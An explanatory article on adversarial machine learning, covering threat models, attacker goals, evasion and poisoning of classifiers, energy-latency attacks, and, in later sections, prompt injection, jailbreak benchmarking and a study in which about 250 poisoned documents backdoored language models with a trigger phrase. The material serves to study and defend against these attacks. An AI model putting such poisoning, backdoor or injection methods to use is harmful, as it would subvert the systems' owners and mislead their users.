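# Adversarial machine learning: threat models, attacker goals and the gap between development and deployment

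## What is adversarial machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make a learning system fail, leak information or serve an attacker, and of how to build systems that withstand them. The field covers both a spammer who rewords an email to get it past a filter and a researcher who imperceptibly alters a photograph so that a neural network labels it an ostrich. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the field by attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems".

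### Learning from examples

A model is a function that a computer fits to data, where a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote down. A classifier is a model whose output is a category. Take a detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals build to collect passwords. It receives a web page and outputs one of two labels, "phishing" or "legitimate". Its builders start from, say, 100,000 pages that people have already labelled, and turn each page into a row of measurements, or features: the age of the web domain, the presence of a password field, the words on the page. Training is then a search for the function that gets these examples least wrong. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search as

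$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is a page and $y_i$ its label. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for each wrong output and is zero when output and label agree. $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of functions the builders are willing to consider, for instance all weighted sums of the features (linear classifiers) or all neural networks of a certain shape. If the family is too rich, the search can end in something useless. The extreme case is a lookup table that reproduces every training label and has nothing to offer on any other page.

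To test the detector, the builders hold some labelled pages back from training and count its errors on them. If the count is low enough, they deploy the detector, which means running it on live pages in a browser or a mail server. In security, owners usually retrain their systems periodically on new data after deployment.

A low error on the held-back pages predicts a low error on future pages only if both come from the same source. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the data a system will encounter have the same distribution as its training data. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that reads handwritten postcodes, since hardly anyone changes their handwriting to fool the machine.

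### Breaking the assumption on purpose

Phishers, on the other hand, have a strong reason to change their pages in response to the detector. Suppose it catches 98 percent of phishing pages in testing. Once it goes live, phishers notice that their victims have stopped arriving. They alter whatever they think the detector measures and keep what the fraud needs, a login form that looks right to a human. The detector now receives pages from a source that nobody sampled, and the 98 percent figure applies to pages that are disappearing. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observes that in spam filtering, fraud detection and several other domains, deploying the system itself causes the data to change.

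Web pages also change when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Banks redesign their login screens, and a detector trained on last year's designs may start to flag the new ones. This is ordinary distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it meets in use, and builders can often keep up with it by retraining. Dalvi and colleagues argue that such retraining does not solve the adversarial problem. Learning methods that track drift account for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier. Phishers change their pages in response to the detector, and can do so again each time it is retrained.

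Deliberately chosen changes to an input can cause far more errors than random noise, even when the changes are much smaller. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compares the two on images of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51 percent. Deliberately chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. In a related test on a small network, random noise of size 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, while chosen changes averaging 0.058 made the network misclassify every image. A detector's good performance on typing errors, odd layouts and broken pages is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against a phisher.

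### The main kinds of attack

The phisher is using *evasion*, which means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. An *adversarial example* is an input made for that purpose.

*Poisoning* means tampering with training data, or with the model itself, to change what the model does later. The phishing detector would be vulnerable if its owners retrained it on pages reported by the public, since phishers can file reports too. Poisoning can also make a system block legitimate content. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) poisoned a statistical spam filter called SpamBayes so that it blocked legitimate mail, reasoning that users who kept losing real mail would switch the filter off. Attack messages needed to make up only a small percentage of the training set. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains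 a trigger chosen by the attacker. A backdoored phishing detector would pass its owners' tests but fail on pages containing the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

Two other attacks seek information about a model or its training data. *Model extraction* is copying a model, or learning its details, by querying it. A phisher with a good copy of the detector could test pages against it in private. *Membership inference* is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This is mostly harmless for a detector trained on public web pages, but if a model was trained on the records of one hospital's cancer patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they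 were diagnosed with cancer.

The newest type of attack targets language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions, and it is *indirect* when the text arrives inside material the model reads. If the detector were a language model used to judge a page, the page could contain instructions addressed to it. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

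### From malicious errors to neural networks

The earliest work on the subject was pure theory and concerned poisoning, although nobody used that word. Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, took up a question that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had opened three years before: if an adversary with unlimited computing power can replace some fraction of the training examples with anything at all, how large can the fraction be before learning becomes impossible? Their answer is that to keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$, the share of corrupted examples $\beta$ must satisfy

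$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90 percent accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limit is one in eleven, about 9 percent.

The argument can be restated with phishing pages. Suppose there are two rare kinds of page, U and W, and two possible worlds. In the first world, U pages are phishing and W pages are legitimate, and each kind makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of its class. In the second world, the classes are swapped. A detector that is wrong about either kind misses the target, so the learner has to find out which world it is in. In the first world, the attacker adds W pages to the phishing examples, so that these contain U pages at rate $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and W pages at rate $\beta$. In the second world, the attacker adds U pages instead, and the rates are swapped. When $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the limit above, the phishing examples look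 the same in both worlds. The attacker makes the legitimate examples match too, by adding U pages to them in the first world and W pages in the second. No algorithm can then do better than guess which world it is in, however much data or computing power it has.

Kearns and Li contrast this with an earlier result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who showed that when labels are wrong at random, some kinds of concept remain learnable at error rates approaching one half. In theory, then, malicious errors can reduce the tolerable error rate from nearly 50 percent to 9 percent, at least in the worst case. The lower figure limits what anyone can guarantee for every possible distribution of data, and a particular detector facing a particular phisher may do better. Theorists still use the malicious-error model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues,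 2025) compares it with a harsher one in which the adversary also picks which examples to corrupt.

Attacks on machine learning moved from theory to practice with spam. Spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning and so, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first that attackers targeted. *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites early subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which a simple keyword rule could catch. Spammers then learned to misspell suspicious words and pad their messages with innocent ones. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers began putting the text inside images. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, so spammers added random noise, making the images resemble the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

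Dalvi and colleagues turned this contest into a formal game in which each side has costs and gains. The spammer disguises a message only if getting it past the filter is worth more than the cheapest disguise that works. A disguise that leaves the message unable to sell anything is useless to the spammer. In their experiments, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best move greatly outperformed an ordinary one. The game's weakness, which they acknowledge, is its assumption that both players know each other's parameters. It is also mostly limited to one move each.

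Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them. They noted that the attacker only needs to find one message that passes and still makes a decent sales pitch, not reconstruct the filter. For linear classifiers, they proved that a manageable number of queries is enough, so keeping the filter's weights secret protects it less than one might have hoped. If features take continuous values, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message through. If features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one, provided every change counts equally.

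In 2006, Barreno and colleagues extended the question from spam to learning systems in general. They produced the first broad taxonomy of attacks, sorted by whether the attacker influences training, how specific the target is and what kind of harm results. They also proposed defences, which they described as speculative. Five years later, Huang and colleagues used the name "adversarial machine learning" for what they called "an emerging field of study", and added privacy violations to the list of harms.

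Many researchers still hoped that the problem was limited to simple, linear classifiers. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got 0.025 percent of the malicious files through, and they attributed this robustness to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recall that the result made them wonder what an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would do. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013 with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors, showed that such an attack easily evaded PDF malware detectors, including neural networks, so the 0.025 percent figure had reflected the weakness of the earlier attack.

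Szegedy and colleagues made nearly the same discovery in the same year while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's output. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but a person could not tell the resulting pictures from the originals. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these pictures and found that many of those made for one network also fooled others, even networks trained on entirely different images. Researchers are still studying why this happens, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution to the theory.

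Newcomers often date the field from the publication of the ostrich pictures because they made such an impression. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and put the start in 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues. As veterans of the earlier period, they have a stake in the matter, but they also document that later researchers spent time rediscovering results from the spam and malware years. If theory counts, 1988 is a better starting date than either. The field has clearly grown since then. In 2017 Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years on the preprint server arXiv. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 references there from 2021 to July 2024. The two counts may differ in scope, but no plausible difference would explain a gap that large.

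### Where the field stops

Vassilev and colleagues exclude from the field failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw. They also exclude attacks that resemble traditional hacking, particularly attacks on the platform that hosts the model, which they assign to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Barreno and colleagues drew a similar line in 2006, reserving "attack" for something aimed at a learner and using "intrusion" for something aimed at a computer. A phisher who rewords a page to lower the score a detector gives it is therefore doing adversarial machine learning, while one who breaks into the detector's server and shuts it down is committing an ordinary break-in.

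The distinction is less clear if the second phisher leaves the server running and edits the model's parameters so that certain pages pass. The break-in is the same, but the result is model poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues include in their taxonomy. The taxonomy also covers attackers who control the source code of the learning algorithm, including the third-party libraries it depends on, and suppliers who add malicious code to a model before handing it over. Any software company would recognise these as supply-chain problems. The glossary also has entries for side channels, which reveal secrets through a program's running time or power consumption, and for an attack that exploits faults in memory chips, though neither has much to do with statistics.

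Criminals have no reason to keep conventional intrusions separate from attacks on models. Biggio and Roli describe phishing kits, packaged tools that break into vulnerable but legitimate websites and hide phishing pages inside them. Breaking into the website is a conventional intrusion, and the victim is a third party with no connection to the detector. But the phishing page is now on an old and respectable domain. If the detector relies on the age of the domain, the intrusion has the same effect as an evasion attack, whether or not the phisher knew that a model was involved.

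Attacks on language models can also lead to data theft of the kind that security teams have handled for decades. Developers increasingly connect the models to company databases or let them run commands, so Vassilev and colleagues list the compromise of connected resources among the possible results of prompt injection. Such an attack can begin with a sentence on a web page.

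## What does a threat model have to state?

A threat model explicitly states an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A claim that a system is secure is meaningful only in relation to a threat model. The phishing detector, for example, may stop a criminal who guesses at its rules but fail against one who has a copy of the model.

### An idea from cryptography

Cryptographers were sorting attacks on ciphers by the codebreaker's access long before anyone attacked a classifier. One codebreaker may have only intercepted messages, while another can choose texts to submit and study the encrypted results. A cipher that withstands the first may not withstand the second, so a claim that it is secure is incomplete unless it names the attack.

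In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Security should depend on the key because designs leak and are slow and expensive to replace, while a key is short and its owner can change it quickly.

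Huang and colleagues apply the principle to learning systems, advising designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Keeping the features secret offers weak protection, because many tasks use the same obvious ones. The training data is a more plausible secret, since companies often protect their users' data anyway. Barreno and colleagues doubt even that, because an attacker who knows anything about the problem already knows part of what the training set contains; spammers, for example, wrote some of the messages used to train spam filters.

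The analogy is imperfect because a learning system has no obvious key. Its trained parameters come closest, but a detector reveals a little about them with every verdict. Barreno and colleagues point out that a reply as plain as "Request denied" lets an attacker map what the system accepts. An attacker who doesn't know what type of boundary the system uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but knowing the algorithm can reduce that to a few well-chosen probes.

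Cryptographers can prove that some systems are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. A threat model in machine learning therefore often describes attacks that people have tried, rather than the assumptions of a proof, as it would in cryptography.

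### Three schemes

The 2006 taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues classifies attacks on three axes, which are influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates *causative* attacks, which alter training, from *exploratory* ones, which probe or mislead the finished model. Specificity runs from *targeted* attacks, where the attacker cares about one particular page, to *indiscriminate* ones, where any phishing page will do. An attack violates *integrity* if malicious items get through, and *availability* if errors become so common that the system is useless. Later work added *privacy* violations. A phisher who files false reports until the detector blocks one bank's real login page carries out a causative, targeted availability attack.

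These labels are enough to classify an attack but not to simulate one, since they leave open what the attacker knows and how much the attacker can change. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) kept the axes and added these details in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014. They write the attacker's goal as a function to maximise, such as the share of malicious samples that the classifier misses. The attacker's knowledge has five components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier. Capability covers how many training and test samples the attacker controls, which of their features the attacker can change, and by how much, given limits such as the phisher's need to keep the login form.

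The fourth element, strategy, follows from the other three if the attacker is rational. In the notation of Biggio and Roli, the attacker solves

$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of samples the attacker starts with and $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ contains every version of them that the attacker is able to produce. $\theta$ stands for the attacker's knowledge and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the result serves the goal. A lazy or clumsy phisher will do worse than the optimum, so assuming rationality is cautious as long as the goal is right. A phisher with some other goal may do something that the calculation never considered.

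Tabassi, Burns and colleagues drafted NIST's first scheme in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), organising it around attacks, defences and consequences. NIST has since replaced it. The 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because they consider it too dependent on the application.

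| What to state | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Not an axis | Classifiers only | Predictive or generative |
| What the attacker wants | Violation and specificity | A function to maximise | Goals and objectives |
| What the attacker can change | Influence on training, or none | Which samples and features, and how far | Life-cycle stage; capabilities and access |
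| What the attacker knows | Not an axis | Five components | White-, grey- or black-box |
| What the attacker does | Not an axis | Derived from the other elements | Named classes of attack |

Even terms that papers share need checking, because their meanings can differ. Biggio and Roli warn that "targeted" sometimes describes an attack on a particular victim and sometimes an attack meant to produce a particular wrong answer.

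### What the attacker can change

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, including the five described here. With *training data control*, an attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples, as a phisher does by reporting pages to a detector that learns from reports. *Model control* is power over the model's parameters, which an attacker may gain by inserting a backdoor or by sending malicious updates to a model that many participants train jointly. *Testing data control* means altering the inputs that the deployed model receives, which every phisher can do with their own pages. *Source code control* covers the learning algorithm and its libraries, many of which are open source. *Query access* means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, which may be only labels or may include the model's confidence.

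The remaining item, the *label limit*, is a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. If the detector's owners accept every report without checking it, the phisher chooses the label. If an employee checks each page first, the phisher has to find pages that the employee will label correctly but that still cause the trained detector to make mistakes.

An attacker's capabilities depend on where the model runs and who uses it. Huang and colleagues had poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes, but they thought it unrealistic for an attack to rely on spam being labelled as legitimate. Individuals and small organisations train the filter on their own mail and have no reason to sabotage it, and tricking them into mislabelling spam is hard. Huang and colleagues add that the situation changes dramatically for web-based mail, where many users may be malicious and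 may mislabel messages on purpose. A threat model for web-based mail should therefore include these attacks, even though the algorithm is the same.

A threat model must also state how much of each capability the attacker has. Huang and colleagues describe two common ways to set this limit. In an insertion model, the attacker fully controls a small number of samples, like a phisher filing reports. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the samples, but each only to a limited degree. The alteration model suits an attacker on a network, whose traffic mixes with everyone else's.

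### What the attacker knows

NIST defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture, training settings and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interfaces as normal users. A grey-box attacker knows something in between.

Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. An attacker who knows what the system is for also knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on, and must have some idea which changes could affect its output. A phisher, for example, knows that a phishing detector examines web pages and that its training set contains phishing pages, possibly including some of the phisher's own.

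A typical grey-box attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data and train a *surrogate*, a stand-in model to attack in private. But the label "grey-box" is too broad to rank attackers, because it also covers attackers who have the parameters but not the training data, and the reverse. Which of these two is more dangerous depends on the attack.

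An attacker's knowledge can make a large difference to the result. Huang and colleagues poisoned a detector of abnormal network traffic by adding traffic while it was learning. They compared an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic, one who could see a single link, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The attacker who could see a single link raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67 to 28 percent, while increasing traffic by an average of 10 percent. Nobody can have the third attacker's knowledge, but they included that case to find the limits of the method.

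An attacker who can read a model's internals cannot necessarily change them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. It distinguishes access to a model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes, from permission to rewrite its parameters. White-box knowledge gives an attacker the first but not the second.

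### One detector, three attackers

Suppose the owners of the phishing detector add a single defence. They run the model on their server, return only the label "phishing" or "legitimate", and limit each account to 50 queries a day. Suppose also that a phisher needs 10,000 queries to find a page that gets through, and that the owners retrain the model every week, which makes old results useless.

The first phisher is an outsider with one account who wants any phishing page to pass. They can edit their own pages and know nothing about the model beyond its replies. Collecting 10,000 answers would take 200 days, and the phisher has only seven days, so the defence holds. With 200 accounts, the same phisher could collect the answers in one day. The attacker's goal and knowledge are unchanged, and a threat model limited to "black-box attacker with query access" would cover both cases.

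The second phisher has the same goal and a copy of the model, perhaps because the owners also ship it inside a browser extension. This attacker can test pages on their own computer without limit and contact the server only when the page is finished, so a defence that relies on the query limit fails.

The third phisher wants the detector to block a bank's real login page, so that annoyed customers turn the detector off. This attacker submits false reports and waits for the weekly retraining. The query limit fails again, this time because the attack needs no queries. Paying people to check the reports would make this attack much harder but would not affect the other two.

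### The dispute over white-box attackers

Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, although few real attackers have that much access. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst case. This is essentially Kerckhoffs's argument. If a defence holds against an attacker who knows everything, it also holds against anyone with the same goal and capabilities who knows less, so its builders don't have to guess which secrets will leak.

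Biggio and Roli call the result of such a test an empirical upper bound on the damage. A weak attack can make that bound too low. The 0.025 percent evasion rate against the PDF malware detector looked like strong evidence of robustness until researchers tried a better attack.

Huang and colleagues, however, warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) argue in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard their parameters closely. They also think query limits can counter most black-box attacks. In their view, the greatest practical threat comes from transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares an input on a surrogate model and sends it to the real system only once.

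Preparing a model for the worst case can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Fenaux and colleagues collected image classifiers from public sources. On the CIFAR-10 image set, those trained to resist attack averaged 87.72 percent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 94.02 percent for the rest. The two groups were not matched pairs, so the difference is only a rough indication of how much accuracy this training sacrifices.

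*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) objects that most tools for testing robustness ignore how feasible an attack is for a particular person. The system's owner instead picks one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and fills in a questionnaire about what that actor could do. Software then combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the attacks by risk. This is closer to the decision an owner has to make, but the ranking depends partly on results that other researchers obtained under their own threat models.

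A white-box test measures how much of a system's security would remain if its secrets got out, not how likely a given phisher is to succeed. For some systems the distinction disappears because attackers can normally get those secrets. Anyone can download a model whose developers have published its parameters, and a detector that runs in a browser also runs on the phisher's computer.

### What a small secret is worth

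Fenaux and colleagues also measured the value of keeping a single fact secret, whether a model is defended at all. In their game, the owner deploys either an ordinary image classifier or a defended one, and the attacker prepares altered images on a surrogate that is also either ordinary or defended. They ran nine published attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

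On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target. For one of the nine attacks on ImageNet, the targets' error rates in percent were:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

An owner who has to announce the choice should announce a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. An owner who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by sometimes deploying an ordinary model, since an attacker who expects a defended one gets only 34.84 percent against it. If $q$ is the probability of deploying the ordinary model, the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate when

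$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07 percent. Secrecy has saved the owner 0.34 percentage points.

Across the nine attacks and two image sets, revealing the choice hurt the owner in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. In the other seven it made no difference. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing the choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt the owner by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 images tested. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and that disclosing even one fact can do non-trivial damage.

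The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Fenaux and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the announcing owner can never do better than the secretive one, because the announcing owner has to commit to a single type of model. The experiment could therefore measure only the size of the disadvantage, which was small. Disclosing code, parameters or the details of a defence might put the owner at a far greater disadvantage, but the experiment did not test this.

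They also tested defended surrogates. Earlier evaluations of transfer attacks had used only ordinary surrogates, in effect assuming that attackers would never think of using a defended one. With defended surrogates allowed, the extra error that the best attack caused in defended CIFAR-10 models rose from 4.61 to 17.19 points. The earlier evaluations had missed almost three quarters of the damage because of an unstated assumption about the attacker, and the missed damage was many times more than secrecy prevented in any of the 18 cases.

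### Why success rates do not compare

Results from different threat models are not directly comparable, even when researchers report them all as percentages, because the share of attacks that succeed depends on the resources the attacker was allowed to use. Wang and colleagues give the example of limits on the share of training data an attacker may poison, on changes to pixels and on queries. Each restricts a different resource, and there is no way to convert 1 percent of a training set into a number of queries. They likewise decline to rank two robot-control systems whose attackers had different permissions, although one system resisted the attack and the other did not. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of robotics, similarly interprets each result under the tasks, training access and physical conditions of the study that produced it.

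Two attackers with the same goal can be compared if one has everything the other has and more. The better-equipped attacker's best attack is then at least as good as the other's, so the phisher with 200 accounts is at least as dangerous as the phisher with one. The phisher who files reports and the phisher who has a copy of the model cannot be compared this way, because each has something the other lacks.

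Even studies of the same type of attack can differ in ways that reverse their conclusions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model answer requests that it would normally refuse. Most such studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

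$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, 90 attempts give a success rate of about 60 percent, although the attack is no better than before.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested two attacks on the same model with the same 50 requests. The first attack succeeded on 32 percent of the requests with one response per request, and the second succeeded on 64 percent with up to 25 responses per request. When both could use up to five responses, the first succeeded on 66 percent and the second on 16 percent. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

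The definition of success can matter even more. In the same study, one attack had a success rate of 96.0 percent when every response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 2.7 percent when a second language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing answers. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final responses merely restated the request. Evaluating a phishing detector also requires deciding whether a page succeeds by passing the filter or must also fool customers, since a page altered heavily enough to pass may no longer fool anyone.

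## What do attackers want?

An attacker may want a system to stop working, to give a particular wrong answer, or to reveal something its owner keeps secret. Vassilev and colleagues call these goals availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on outputs. These goals require different kinds of access and leave different traces, so an owner who monitors only a model's accuracy will notice some attacks and miss others.

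### Availability: making a system useless or slow

An attacker can sabotage a learning system by making it wrong so often that its owners switch it off. This usually requires some control over the training data or the model. The attacker acts before or during training, and the damage appears once the model is in use.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controls 1 percent of the training messages can make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. A focused version of the attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could use it to block a rival's offer. Vassilev and colleagues class the general attack as white-box, so the 1 percent figure applies to a very well-informed attacker.

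Sabotage on this scale is hard to hide, because a large drop in quality usually shows up in the figures that owners already monitor. It can also take a lot of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share $\beta$ of the training text was corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean material. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

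$$\Delta(\beta) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\beta)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\beta^{a}$$

The values of $a$ that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts that $a$ should be 2. Training on clean data leaves the model where its error is lowest. A little poison moves it from that point by a distance proportional to $\beta$, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measurements show that this argument is incomplete. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a saboteur facing a larger training set needs more poison.

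The other way to sabotage a system is to make it slow or expensive. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that force a model to perform far more computation than usual, and the attacker may need only the ability to submit queries. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts the first results with such inputs, which researchers call sponge examples. With white-box access, attackers increased the energy use and delay of language models about thirtyfold. In a black-box test, a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about one millisecond to several seconds. Sponge examples are designed to leave the model's answer unchanged, so an owner who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

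*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that black-box attackers can take prohibitively long to find a sponge example through queries, partly because the target responds more slowly as the attack improves. An attacker with a role in training can avoid this search. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, tampered with a model's training so that every input took more energy to process. The attacker needed to control only a few model updates, as an outside contractor might, and the attack almost cancelled the benefit of specialised hardware. A competitor or an extortionist might profit from such an attack, but most other attackers would only increase the victim's electricity bill.

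### Integrity: getting the wrong answer

Integrity attacks make a system produce outputs that serve the attacker. Evasion attacks happen after deployment and require control only over the attacker's own inputs, while poisoning attacks require access to the training data or the model before deployment. Either kind can be indiscriminate, like an ordinary phisher's, or targeted, like that of a spy who needs a specific page to reach a specific executive.

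Indiscriminate evasion is easier than targeted evasion because the phisher can throw away the pages that fail. Poisoning with a narrow target, however, is hard to notice. If poisoning makes a detector wrong about one bank's login page in a test set of 10,000 pages, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. If it made the detector wrong about every tenth page, accuracy would fall by about ten points and the owners would probably keep the old version. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". They cite an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all the pages of one bank.

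A backdoor is harder still to find by testing, because the attacker chooses when it appears. If a share $t$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, the measured error is

$$e = (1-t)\,e_{\text{clean}} + t\,e_{\text{trigger}}$$

The owners don't know the trigger, so $t$ is normally zero and $e_{\text{trigger}}$ can be 100 percent without affecting the result. Making the test set larger does not help unless some of the added inputs contain the trigger. This might happen by chance with the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used as triggers in face recognition. It will not happen if the trigger is something nobody else would ever write or wear.

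Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, no inspection of the training data can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs there naturally. A detector may learn that pages with a certain seal are legitimate because a real bank uses the seal or because a phisher planted it. The examples look the same in both cases, so the owners need outside information, such as who supplied the examples, to tell the difference.

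### How much poison does a backdoor need?

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has a small chance of contributing to the training data. Studies before 2025 usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more text, so this assumption makes attacks on large models look impractical. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and an attacker would have to supply 260 million of them to reach 0.1 percent, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

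In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

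The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. Although the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent of the smallest's, the extra clean text made almost no difference. One explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

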